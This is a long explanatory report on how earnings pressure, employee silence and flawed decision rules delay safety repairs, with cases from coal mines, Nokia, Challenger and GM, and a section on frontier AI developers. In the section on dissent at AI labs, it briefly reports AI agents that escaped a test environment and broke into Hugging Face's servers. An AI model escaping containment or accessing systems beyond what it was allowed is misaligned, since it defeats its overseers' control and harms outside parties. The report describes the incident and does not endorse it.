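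The difference was 2.74 extra injuries per 100 workers, or 33 per cent of the rate at the comparison workplaces. Other ways of choosing the comparison group gave differences of 21 to 44 per cent. It is hard to believe that losing one analyst had so large an effect, since the gap between lightly and heavily covered companies, which differ by many analysts, was only 16 per cent. With just sixteen events, something else that happened to the affected companies could have inflated the result.

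Analysts can have this effect without caring about workers, because accidents cost shareholders money. Bradley and colleagues searched 24,971 transcripts of earnings calls and found 2,273 cases in which executives or analysts discussed workplace safety. These discussions were about 40 per cent more likely at companies covered by many analysts than at those covered by few. Companies with more coverage were also more likely to tie executives' pay to safety, although only about 5 per cent of the observations in that part of the study involved such a contract. Analysts based within 100 kilometres of a workplace made more difference than distant ones, perhaps because they visit. The published version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2022) adds that the link between coverage and safety is stronger at companies with weak internal governance.

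In *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, Abdulsalam (2022) also used brokerage mergers, but found that companies treated their employees better after losing analyst coverage. The study measured employee treatment in general, so it doesn't directly contradict the injury result, though it weakens the case that analysts protect workers. Pressure from short sellers, who bet against a company's shares, may also do harm. Qian, Crilly and colleagues (2023) found injury rates 10 per cent higher at companies under such pressure, according to a summary in UCLA Anderson Review.

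### Listed and private owners

Coal mines allow a closer comparison, because the same mine can pass from a private owner to a listed one. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied 4,257 American mines and followed those that made this change. After a listed company bought a mine, or its owner went public, inspectors cited it for 57 per cent more violations of the kinds that rarely cause accidents, but they found no increase in the kinds most likely to cause them. Deaths rose about fourfold relative to the average mine, although deaths at any one mine are rare and only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed.

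The mines' output per hour also rose 13 per cent, which would be worth about $3.2 million a year to the average mine, and violations rose mainly where productivity had grown most. All of this happened in years when coal prices were falling. In such years, shareholders can't easily tell whether bad luck or bad management has lowered profits, so a manager has more reason to protect the profit figures.

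But the stock market is only part of the explanation. The change appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, where a private owner would have lived among the miners and their families. When the regulator's inspection offices moved further away, safety worsened only at mines with listed owners. Some of the difference may come from losing a local owner who felt responsible for the miners, so a sale to a distant private buyer might have had the same effect.

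Outside coal mining, *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite in OSHA injury records. Listed companies had fewer injuries than comparable private ones, which the paper attributes to scrutiny. Newspapers pay more attention to safety problems at listed companies, and when local papers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Regulators were also more likely to make non-routine inspections of listed companies and fined them more heavily for violations. Claire Liang told Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that reporters and inspectors have limited time, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on the more visible companies.

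Coal mining may be an exception because federal inspectors already watch mines closely, whoever owns them. Listing a mining company on a stock exchange then adds pressure from shareholders but little new scrutiny, while in industries with fewer inspections a listing adds both.

Private-equity buyouts take listed companies off the stock market, so they offer a test of whether safety improves when market pressure on earnings is removed. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after such buyouts, which Bradley and colleagues attribute to relief from short-term pressure. According to UCLA Anderson Review, another reason is that the new owners plan to resell the company and want a clean safety record when buyers examine it. If so, the companies became safer even though their new owners also had a fairly short horizon.

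### How pressure and scrutiny combine

The findings on forecasts and on analysts can both be true, because scrutiny affects a company all the time and a forecast matters most when profit is close to it. In the invented example of the $20 million repair, suppose the manager gives today's share price a weight of 2 per cent. If the repair causes a miss, the $900 million fall in market value counts for $18 million in the manager's calculation. If the company is comfortably ahead of its forecast, the fall is $400 million and counts for $8 million.

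If the company expects to pay for a tenth of the $50 million in harm from waiting, that harm counts for just $4.9 million, and the manager postpones the repair in both cases. If attention from analysts, reporters and inspectors makes the company expect to pay for a quarter, the harm counts for about $12 million. The manager then makes the repair when the company is comfortably ahead of its forecast, but still postpones it when the company is close. Scrutiny has made the company safer on average, but the danger remains when the company is close to its forecast. The manager would make the repair in both cases only if the company expected to pay for at least about 37 per cent of the harm.

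When Bradley and colleagues included both measures in the same calculations, injuries were higher at companies that just met the earnings forecast and lower at companies followed by more analysts, in all eight versions they tried. Because they used the same injury records as Caskey and Ozel, their result is a useful check on the method but not independent confirmation.

Supervision from inside the company can become a source of pressure. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020; also summarised in UCLA Anderson Review) found that workplaces within easy travelling distance of headquarters normally had fewer violations than more distant ones. When managers were under pressure to meet a forecast, the nearby workplaces had more, possibly because visiting executives came to ask about output.

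### Other explanations for the figures

Researchers can't assign earnings pressure to companies at random, so they need to check other explanations, such as the possibility that injuries affect profits rather than the reverse. But accidents cost money, so they should push companies below their forecasts rather than slightly above them.

A busy year is a more serious alternative explanation. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that high metal prices raised injuries and safety violations at American metal mines, because the output lost to time spent on safety was then worth more. Extra cash without extra demand lowered injuries. But a boom should help companies beat their forecasts comfortably, and companies that did so had fewer injuries than those that just met their forecasts. The coal-mine result can't come from a boom either, since it appeared when prices were falling.

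A difference in management is harder to rule out. A company that meets its forecast year after year may run everything on tight budgets, which could lead to injuries even if no one published a forecast. Controlling for size, debt and industry doesn't remove this possibility. Studies of brokerage closures and changes of mine ownership address it better because they compare the same workplace before and after an event, but neither isolates the pressure of a particular forecast.

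Employers fill in the injury logs themselves, and a manager who would cut safety spending to protect a profit figure might also leave injuries out. In that case the true gap is larger than 12 per cent. Unionised American coal mines had fewer deaths and serious injuries than non-union mines between 1993 and 2010 but more recorded injuries overall, probably because their miners reported more of the minor ones. OSHA warns in the notes to its *Establishment Specific Injury and Illness Data* that some errors remain, and that it would be a mistake to call the workplaces with the highest rates the most dangerous. Random errors matter less in an average over thousands of workplaces, but companies that report injuries honestly can still look worse than those that hide them. Deaths are harder to hide, as are violations that inspectors record.

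### From factories to AI developers

An AI developer can hurry its engineers or shorten its testing much as a factory can hurry its workers or cut training, and outsiders would find the saving just as hard to see in its accounts. But a faulty AI model mostly harms customers and strangers, whereas a factory's injured workers are on its payroll and their injuries raise its insurance premium. The Chinese and American pollution results are therefore probably a better guide than the injury results to how a developer under pressure would behave.

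The coal mines may be even closer to the dangers that frontier developers worry about. Mines with listed owners took more of the risks that rarely lead to an accident. A developer that did the same would save time on almost every launch, and its incident record would look good until the first serious failure. The metal mines are relevant too, because a developer with fast-growing demand loses more revenue for each week it pauses, whether or not it has a forecast to meet.

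The effect of earnings pressure on safety would be difficult to measure at AI developers. Caskey and Ozel studied 868 companies over ten years, using injuries counted under common rules. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, some have no public shareholders, and no regulator has ten years of comparable figures on the harm their models cause.

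## How bad news is held back from superiors and investors

A manager can't weigh a repair against the quarter's forecast without knowing the repair is needed. At the invented invoice company, the warning took 35 days to get from the engineer to someone who could postpone the release, even though everybody in between passed it on. In real companies, many warnings never reach anyone who can act on them.

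People dislike giving bad news even when they have nothing to lose by it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the mum effect in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they let volunteers overhear a message asking someone called Glenn Lester to call home at once for either very good or very bad news. Volunteers who heard the good-news message were more willing to pass it on than those who heard the bad-news one, though neither group had a relationship with Lester to protect or any punishment to fear.

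*It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment with 309 people, in which the reluctance to share bad news was the same whether the recipient made contact face to face, by text message or by email. The results were more consistent with a private fear of upsetting the recipient than with a wish to look good. If this also holds at work, some people would still withhold bad news even if they were promised that they wouldn't be punished for sharing it.

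### What employees keep from their bosses

Employees often have to report bad news to someone who decides their pay. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence spreads through an organisation as employees talk to each other, see what happens to colleagues who object, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) is based on interviews with 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. Twenty-six of those 34 gave some indication that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also keeping quiet.

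Apart from inexperience or junior rank, the reason people gave most often for staying silent was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer (30 per cent). The next most common reasons were fear of damaging working relationships (27.5 per cent) and the feeling that nothing would change (25 per cent). Fewer people feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion (22.5 per cent), or worried about hurting somebody else (20 per cent).

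Forty MBA students are a small and unusual sample, and they needed to have kept silent only once to be counted. Few of the issues they kept quiet about endangered anyone. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 per cent had felt unable to discuss. But reporting a faulty product usually also means criticising the people who built it, so an engineer who finds a fault has to worry about that too.

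Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews and surveys to identify the rules about speaking up that employees follow without testing them. Employees assume that a boss who set up the current way of working will take criticism of it personally, and that speaking up harms careers. They also believe they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others. They apply these rules even to harmless messages. Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that she and Detert reviewed interviews with more than 230 employees of a high-tech multinational and found them withholding ideas for improving the work.

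The rule that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution probably delays responses to danger more than any other. When the possible damage is enormous, an employee who waits for solid data will say nothing until long after the company should have acted. The rule is sensible for everyday complaints, where it saves managers a lot of time.

A friendly supervisor has only limited influence on whether employees think they can speak up. The 89 interviews in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, conducted at a high-tech multinational, showed that leaders at every level, up to senior managers, affect this too. Morrison and two colleagues found in a laboratory experiment and two surveys that feeling powerless plays a key part in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. Junior engineers are often the first to see a fault, but they have the least power.

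### A warning with five managers to pass

Suppose a warning has to get past five managers, and each one passes it on intact with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

So a company whose managers are honest four times out of five loses two warnings in three. If each manager passes on nine in ten, 59 per cent arrive. The company could instead keep its managers as they are and open a second channel, also five managers long, perhaps through a risk department. The warning then fails only if both channels fail:

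1 − (1 − 0.33)² = 0.55

That is slightly worse than making the original five managers a little more candid.

These figures assume that the managers act independently of each other and that the channels do too, which is probably not true in practice. If all five managers stop the same fifth of warnings, the ones everybody knows the chief executive hates, 80 per cent get through rather than 33, but the missing fifth may be the warnings the chief executive most needs. Dependence between channels is more obviously harmful. If the risk department stops exactly the warnings that the managers stop, the second channel adds nothing and the figure stays at 33 per cent.

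Managers can also weaken a warning as they pass it up. Suppose the engineer is 95 per cent sure of a fault, and each of the five managers lowers the estimate by a tenth. The executive hears 56 per cent. An executive who believed that figure would reasonably wait, because it is below the invoice company's 77 per cent threshold for acting.

If an engineer reports a fault every month and each report has a one-in-three chance of reaching superiors, the company learns of the fault, but only after about three months on average. The delay is much longer if the engineer gives up after the first attempt.

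### Nokia's software

Nokia, the Finnish company that sold half the world's smartphones in 2007, knew about Apple's iPhone roughly a year before it went on sale. Its chief executive agreed that the lack of touch screens was the company's biggest competitive weakness and brought it up at every executive group meeting. By the autumn of 2010, Nokia still had no phone to match the iPhone, and its share of the smartphone market had fallen to about a third.

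In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) investigated what had gone wrong through 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They concluded that top and middle managers had been afraid of different things.

Nokia's top managers feared competitors and shareholders. One said that an executive who missed the quarterly targets would very soon be a former executive. Middle managers thought little of the iPhone, which at first lacked a fast data connection, but they feared their superiors and one another. The chairman, who had run the company until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at people in front of their colleagues. He once told a hall of developers that 15 per cent of them would be gone by his next visit if nothing changed. Another executive pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Middle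 managers who fell out of favour had few other employers of Nokia's standing to move to in Finland.

Nokia's main smartphone operating system, Symbian, was old and hard to work with, and its replacement was years away, but top managers still wanted new phones quickly. The software units agreed to dates they privately thought impossible, because managers who objected lost their responsibilities to somebody who promised more. One middle manager remembered supervisors asking for the points on a chart to be moved before they showed it to executives. Another said his unit kept quiet about a delay because it expected a different unit to miss its deadline first, and could then ask for six more weeks without taking the blame.

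One top manager recalled that phones came out one or two years late, but in meetings people always said they were a month or two from being ready. Nobody began improvements that would have taken six months, because they would have seemed to delay a nearly finished phone by a long time. A company can put off a six-month repair for years this way, since each decision to wait looks reasonable at the time.

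Nokia's top managers couldn't check what they heard, because none of them had real expertise in software. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs. His staff at Apple were also afraid of him, but he knew the product too well for them to mislead him easily. In 2009 Nokia launched the N97, which was supposed to beat the iPhone but barely worked. One top manager said its poor quality came as a surprise. Nokia replaced its chief executive in 2010, turned to Microsoft for software in 2011 and sold Microsoft its phone business in 2013.

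The interviews took place after Nokia's collapse, when former executives had a reason to say that nobody had told them the bad news. But middle managers confirmed it, even though this meant admitting that they had misled their bosses. Vuori and Huy also asked people at different levels about the same events and compared their answers with internal documents and with accounts of fear at Nokia from as early as 2007. They sent a summary to 331 former managers, of whom 37 replied and 34 agreed with it. The other 294 did not reply, so it is unknown whether they agreed.

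Nokia's history alone can't show how much of its failure came from fear and how much from the difficulty of turning a phone manufacturer into a software company. More courage among middle managers might not have saved it either. One software leader, who had over 15 years at Nokia and millions of euros of his own, told top managers bluntly what he thought, and they sidelined him. Nokia later moved from phones to network equipment, a radical change that *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) links to a different way of making strategy that kept its leaders' emotions in check.

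Nokia's top managers also held back bad news. One couldn't say publicly that Symbian was no good, because he feared for its sales. The chief executive said publicly that nothing Apple had shown required Nokia to change its thinking. The middle managers who were supposed to fix the software heard these reassurances to investors too, saw good quarterly figures and a calm stock market, and concluded that they had little to worry about.

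### Bad news saved up for investors

An executive who owns shares gains from good news as soon as it is out. The problem behind bad news may go away if the executive waits, since another customer may replace the one that left, or a second test may contradict the first. So the executive has a reason to announce good news and delay bad news, at least until there is too much of it to hide.

S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki tested whether managers delay bad news in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009). If managers let good news out early and save up bad news, the share price will already reflect most of the good news by the time it is formally announced, so it should fall further on bad announcements than it rises on good ones. They found this pattern when companies changed their dividends and when managers issued earnings forecasts.

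Heavy selling after bad news is consistent with managers having withheld it. It is also consistent with John Graham's comparison to a cockroach, where seeing one suggests that more are hidden. Investors who suspect hidden trouble will sell heavily even if the company told them everything straight away. Managers also have a reason to release bad news early, since shareholders sue companies that delayed disclosing it.

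In *R² Around the World* (2006), Li Jin and Stewart Myers model how insiders hide bad results from investors. In their model, outsiders see only part of a company's results. Insiders normally take some of the company's cash for themselves, and in a bad period they hide the loss by taking less. After a long enough run of bad results, they refuse to absorb any more, all the losses they have hidden come out at once, and the share price crashes. Jin and Myers compared 40 stock markets between 1990 and 2001 and found that crashes were more frequent in countries where companies were less transparent.

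To measure crashes, researchers take a company's weekly returns and subtract the part that movements in the whole market explain. In a common version, a crash is a week in which the remainder, W, falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below the company's average for the year. If W followed a normal distribution, that would happen in one week in a thousand, or to about 5 per cent of companies in any year. Researchers also measure how lopsided the returns are, with m as the average of W and s as its standard deviation:

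negative skewness = −[average of (W − m)³] / s³

Suppose a company has one piece of good news and one piece of bad news in every period, each worth 1 per cent of its share price. If it announced both each time, the price wouldn't move. If it announces only the good news for five periods, then releases all six pieces of bad news along with the good news in the sixth, the price rises by 1 per cent five times and then drops by 5 per cent. The price ends up roughly where it would have been anyway, but the returns have a skewness of -1.8, compared with zero for a symmetrical pattern.

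A factory fire can crash the share price of an honest company, so a single crash is weak evidence that managers were hiding bad news. Crashes are more useful as evidence when researchers can show that they are more common where hiding is easier, as Jin and Myers did.

Holding back bad news delays the response to a fault because a company often can't repair the fault without revealing it. A recall has to go through the regulator and reach every owner, and its cost appears in the accounts. A software update can show attackers where the vulnerability was. An executive who isn't ready to disclose such a fault therefore can't order the repair. The SEC's allegation about Wells Fargo's unused accounts fits this pattern. When a company can fix a fault quietly, the wish to avoid embarrassing news might even speed up the repair, since the surest way to avoid such news is to fix the fault before it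 hurts anyone.

### Carmakers that wait for company

*Hiding in the Herd* examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years, using a statistical model in which each recall temporarily raises the chance of another. It found that 73 per cent of the recalls came in clusters. Typically, after 16 days without a recall, one carmaker announced one and an average of 7.6 more followed, in a cluster lasting 34 days. The researchers counted 266 clusters, according to the Kelley School of Business.

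The stock market gives carmakers a reason to wait for another company to announce a recall first. The company that started a cluster of recalls lost up to 67 per cent more in share value than those that followed. Followers benefited less as more days passed after the first recall, and the penalty for going first was larger after a longer period without recalls. George Ball, one of the researchers who studied the recalls, said that carmakers are delaying "either consciously or unconsciously" until they can hide among other companies' recalls. Nokia's software units did the same when each waited for another to admit a delay.

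Recalls can cluster for more innocent reasons. Carmakers buy from the same suppliers, so one bad part can lead to several recalls within weeks. A rival's recall may also prompt engineers to check their own cars. Investors may mark down other carmakers' shares as soon as the first recall is announced, which could explain why those shares fall less after later recalls. To tell whether carmakers are waiting for a rival's recall before announcing their own, researchers would need to know when each company first learned of its defect. If they are, the clusters suggest that they wait weeks rather than the years that Wells Fargo took, though even a few weeks' delay leaves drivers at risk from defects such as faulty brakes.

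### Dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers at frontier AI developers have less to fear from their bosses than Nokia's middle managers did, because rival companies are eager to hire them. But much of their wealth is in their employer's shares. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back any such shares. The company then dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

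Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He had worked there for four months, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, and still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. In a post on X that had more than 115 million views within days, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

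Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that an excessive fear of OpenAI and China was helping people justify pushing ahead. Some coverage called him a whistleblower, although he didn't report a hidden fault.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei answered with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Huamani reported that Anthropic's own filing for its share sale warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning had therefore reached the company's leaders and investors well before the shares began trading,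 so any delay here is in deciding what to do about it.

It is harder to say whether smaller, more specific warnings still reach superiors as easily at Anthropic. Former employees and others familiar with the company said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre and making it something on which AI companies compete. We can't tell much from either statement about how the company treats engineers who have awkward test results.

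The dispute at OpenAI is about one channel for warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

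OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

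*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

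By 9 October OpenAI had not said what information the researchers shared or what they had done wrong with it, so outsiders can't tell whether they went beyond what their jobs allowed. OpenAI's motive is also unclear. Developers have secrets worth protecting, including details that would help an attacker, and a developer that can't trust its staff with them may let evaluators see less. But a company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose message it dislikes. If that happened here, both accounts would be partly true.

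The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. No published survey of OpenAI's staff tests this, though the research on silence would lead us to expect it. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had learned to keep quiet partly by watching what happened to others, and an employee who can't tell which message to METR was unacceptable has good reason to send fewer. An outside evaluator is valuable as a second channel because it doesn't depend on the company's managers, but it loses some of that value if employees think those managers may dismiss them for how they use it.

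## How decision rules let a known risk stand

People with the authority to act can receive a warning and still change nothing. They may think the risk isn't proven or is no worse than last year. Whether they act depends largely on how much proof they require and who has to supply it.

### How sure a company should be before it acts

Suppose a fault will cause a loss L with probability p, and removing it costs C. If no further test is coming, acting is worthwhile when

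p × L > C, or p > C/L

If the loss would be $1 billion and acting would cost $50 million, the company should act as soon as p is above 5 per cent. The invoice company's threshold was much higher, at 77 per cent, because waiting three weeks would do little harm and the test would settle the matter.

If a company waits until it is 95 per cent sure before acting, then just below that threshold it accepts an expected loss of almost $950 million to save $50 million. Meta, for example, required 95 per cent certainty before banning an advertiser for fraud.

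The 5 per cent rule is uncomfortable to follow. An executive who acts on twenty warnings, each with a 5 per cent chance of being right, spends $1 billion in total and prevents, on average, one $1 billion loss. The other nineteen actions turn out to have been unnecessary, and nobody sees the loss that was prevented.

Companies also have a reason not to write the calculation down. In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, a junior engineer at General Motors (GM), estimated what fires after collisions cost the company. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) reports that he assumed 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each and arrived at $2.40 a car. On that reasoning, a safer fuel tank was worth fitting only if it cost less than $2.40 a car. Ivey added that it was impossible to put a value on human life, but the memo became central evidence in lawsuits over burned passengers. In 1999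 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge later reduced. If a company responds by keeping such calculations off paper, it still has a threshold, but nobody can check it.

### Challenger and the damage that became normal

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. On some flights the gas damaged the seals. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching *Challenger* below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. It was 36°F (2°C) at liftoff on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

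The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded from the original documents that managers at NASA, the American space agency, had followed safety rules in the launch. She had begun studying it as a case of misconduct, because the official inquiry seemed to show managers breaking those rules to keep to a schedule. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she calls the disaster a "mistake, not misconduct" and traces it to the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

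Each time a booster came back damaged, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of increased risk. They looked for a cause, usually found one specific to that flight, fixed it, and showed by tests and calculations that the seal could tolerate the damage. They then classed the risk as acceptable. When damage appeared again, sometimes after several flights without any, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so nobody ever had to decide whether to accept the whole accumulated change at once.

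NASA's reviews were meant to catch this kind of drift, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the booster group for information about the boosters. They could challenge a weak analysis but were unlikely to notice when a sound-looking one rested on a wrong assumption.

On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. The Thiokol engineers had rushed to finish their charts before midnight, when costly launch preparations would begin, and NASA managers found errors in them. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer and came back recommending a launch. People at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at the other sites had expected a cancellation. The engineers had the data to convince NASA, although some said afterwards that they hadn't. Two investigators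 later plotted temperature against seal damage for every launch, and the connection was clear.

NASA sensibly demanded rigorous numbers as proof that a launch was safe, but it wrongly applied the same standard to engineers' warnings that a launch was dangerous. Vaughan argues that in such unfamiliar conditions, the doubts of the people who worked most closely with the seals should have been enough to stop the launch.

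Vaughan's evidence counts heavily against the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew. All but one of the contractor's engineers left the call expecting more damage but no catastrophe. But her evidence doesn't rule out financial pressure as a cause. NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would earn money from commercial satellites, and Vaughan says concern about cost and schedule kept the booster group from stopping flights for the long tests it needed. Pressure therefore helped to keep the evidence limited, and people then made an honest mistake in judging it. Official documents may also understate the pressure, since an engineer has to record a technical reason for accepting a risk but has no reason to record a manager's impatience.

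Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* and another seven people after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing. The investigation board, on which Vaughan worked, reached conclusions much like hers about *Challenger*.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from such disasters to AI. One of its examples is Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX airliner was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer relies on past success in the same way if it treats a model's good record in a chat window as evidence that the model will be safe with access to a company's payments.

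### Near misses that count as successes

The shuttle's safe returns reassured NASA more than they should have. Suppose engineers initially thought it equally likely that a shuttle would be lost once in 25 flights or once in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the 24 flights without a loss before the *Challenger* accident lower the chance that the worse figure is right from 50 per cent to 28 per cent, which is still far too high to ignore. If the seal damage found on some of those flights was three times as likely under the worse figure, the chance rises to 54 per cent, so the engineers should have been slightly more worried than before the first flight.

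People tend to treat a near miss as a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each case, but the lucky manager was rated about the same as the successful one and much better than the one who failed.

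In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Everyone got the same data on failures, but one group also got a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risk. The risk felt smaller to them, though they hadn't necessarily calculated a lower probability of failure.

These experiments are the best evidence that a known risk can go unaddressed without any financial pressure, because the participants had no shareholders, forecast or bonus to protect. But they were playing a game, and an engineer who has watched a real machine nearly fail may react more strongly. Companies can make the error worse by how they reward people. If a manager who got away with a risky launch is promoted just like one who ran a safe project, colleagues will learn to take the same risk.

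### General Motors: nine years of committees

In some GM cars, a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition key while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM took more than nine years to recall the cars. It later admitted how the delay happened in a statement of facts attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

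Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the ignition switch turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. The engineer in charge, who said he was tired of "the switch from hell", approved it rather than slow production. Customers, journalists and GM's test drivers soon reported that cars were stalling. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries over five years. It closed the first in March 2005 because none of the remedies was "an acceptable business case", though changing the head of the key would have cost less than a dollar a car. During a second inquiry, GM agreed to change the key but then dropped the plan.

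Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM's board hired to investigate, found that the engineers had misclassified the fault. They regarded it as "annoying but not particularly problematic" (quoted in MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). They reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road, so they compared remedies by price. A presentation to one committee on 1 March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch (Valukas, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, 2014).

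The engineers were right about the probability, p, since they knew the keys turned, but they greatly underestimated the loss, L. When GM finally strengthened the switch for new cars in 2006, the change cost 90 cents a part and about $400,000 in tooling, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014). Fitting the stronger switch from the start in all 2.6 million cars that GM later recalled would have cost about $2.7 million. The defect ended up costing GM more than $2 billion, Reuters reported. A one-in-700 chance of a loss that large would have justified the better switch.

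Some employees at the company had understood by 2001 that the airbags would lose power if the key moved out of position, but the engineers who studied the stalls in 2004 and 2005 didn't know this. The airbag module worked as designed when it shut down with the ignition. Kroll and colleagues stress that parts that work as specified can cause accidents in combination. They criticise AI developers for testing models mainly in isolation, since benchmark scores don't measure what happens once a model is connected to other software and to the people who use it.

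GM's procedure gave no single person the job of deciding. A suspected fault was supposed to pass from investigators to a review meeting, then to two other groups, then to a committee of three vice-presidents. Only those three could order a recall, and without their decision nobody was authorised to report a defect to the regulator. If the investigators didn't put a fault on the agenda, it never reached them. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas wrote of an "astonishing number of committees" and said he couldn't identify any actual decision-maker. Employees called their habit of crossing their arms and pointing at each other the "GM salute".

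Budgets gave staff another reason to leave the problem to someone else. According to a passage from Valukas's report in Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, staff who proposed a change that affected other vehicles also became responsible for its cost in those vehicles. The switch was in several models, so anyone who proposed fixing it could have been charged for all of them.

Meanwhile, in July 2004, a mother of three died in a crash in which her airbags didn't inflate, and similar deaths followed almost every year. In February 2007 a Wisconsin police officer linked the key's position to the airbags in a report on a crash that had killed two teenagers. GM's investigators didn't make the connection until the spring of 2012, when engineers at a scrapyard noticed how easily a key turned and measured the force with a scale for weighing fish. They had been confused partly because the engineer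 who strengthened the switch in 2006 had kept the old part number, so the good and bad switches looked identical.

Proper measurements confirmed the fault in May 2012, but GM didn't recall the first cars until February 2014. A fund GM set up accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, CNNMoney (2015) reported. GM acknowledged 15 deaths, counting only crashes in which the switch might have stopped the front airbags from inflating.

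People have argued ever since about whether cost or error caused the delay. Anton R. Valukas told a Senate subcommittee that the engineers focused on cost because they had failed to see a safety defect (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the report had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost (DBusiness, *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*). But a federal official involved in the criminal case said GM had turned down the cheap new key because of its cost (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, accused Valukas of leaving out documents showing that senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect.

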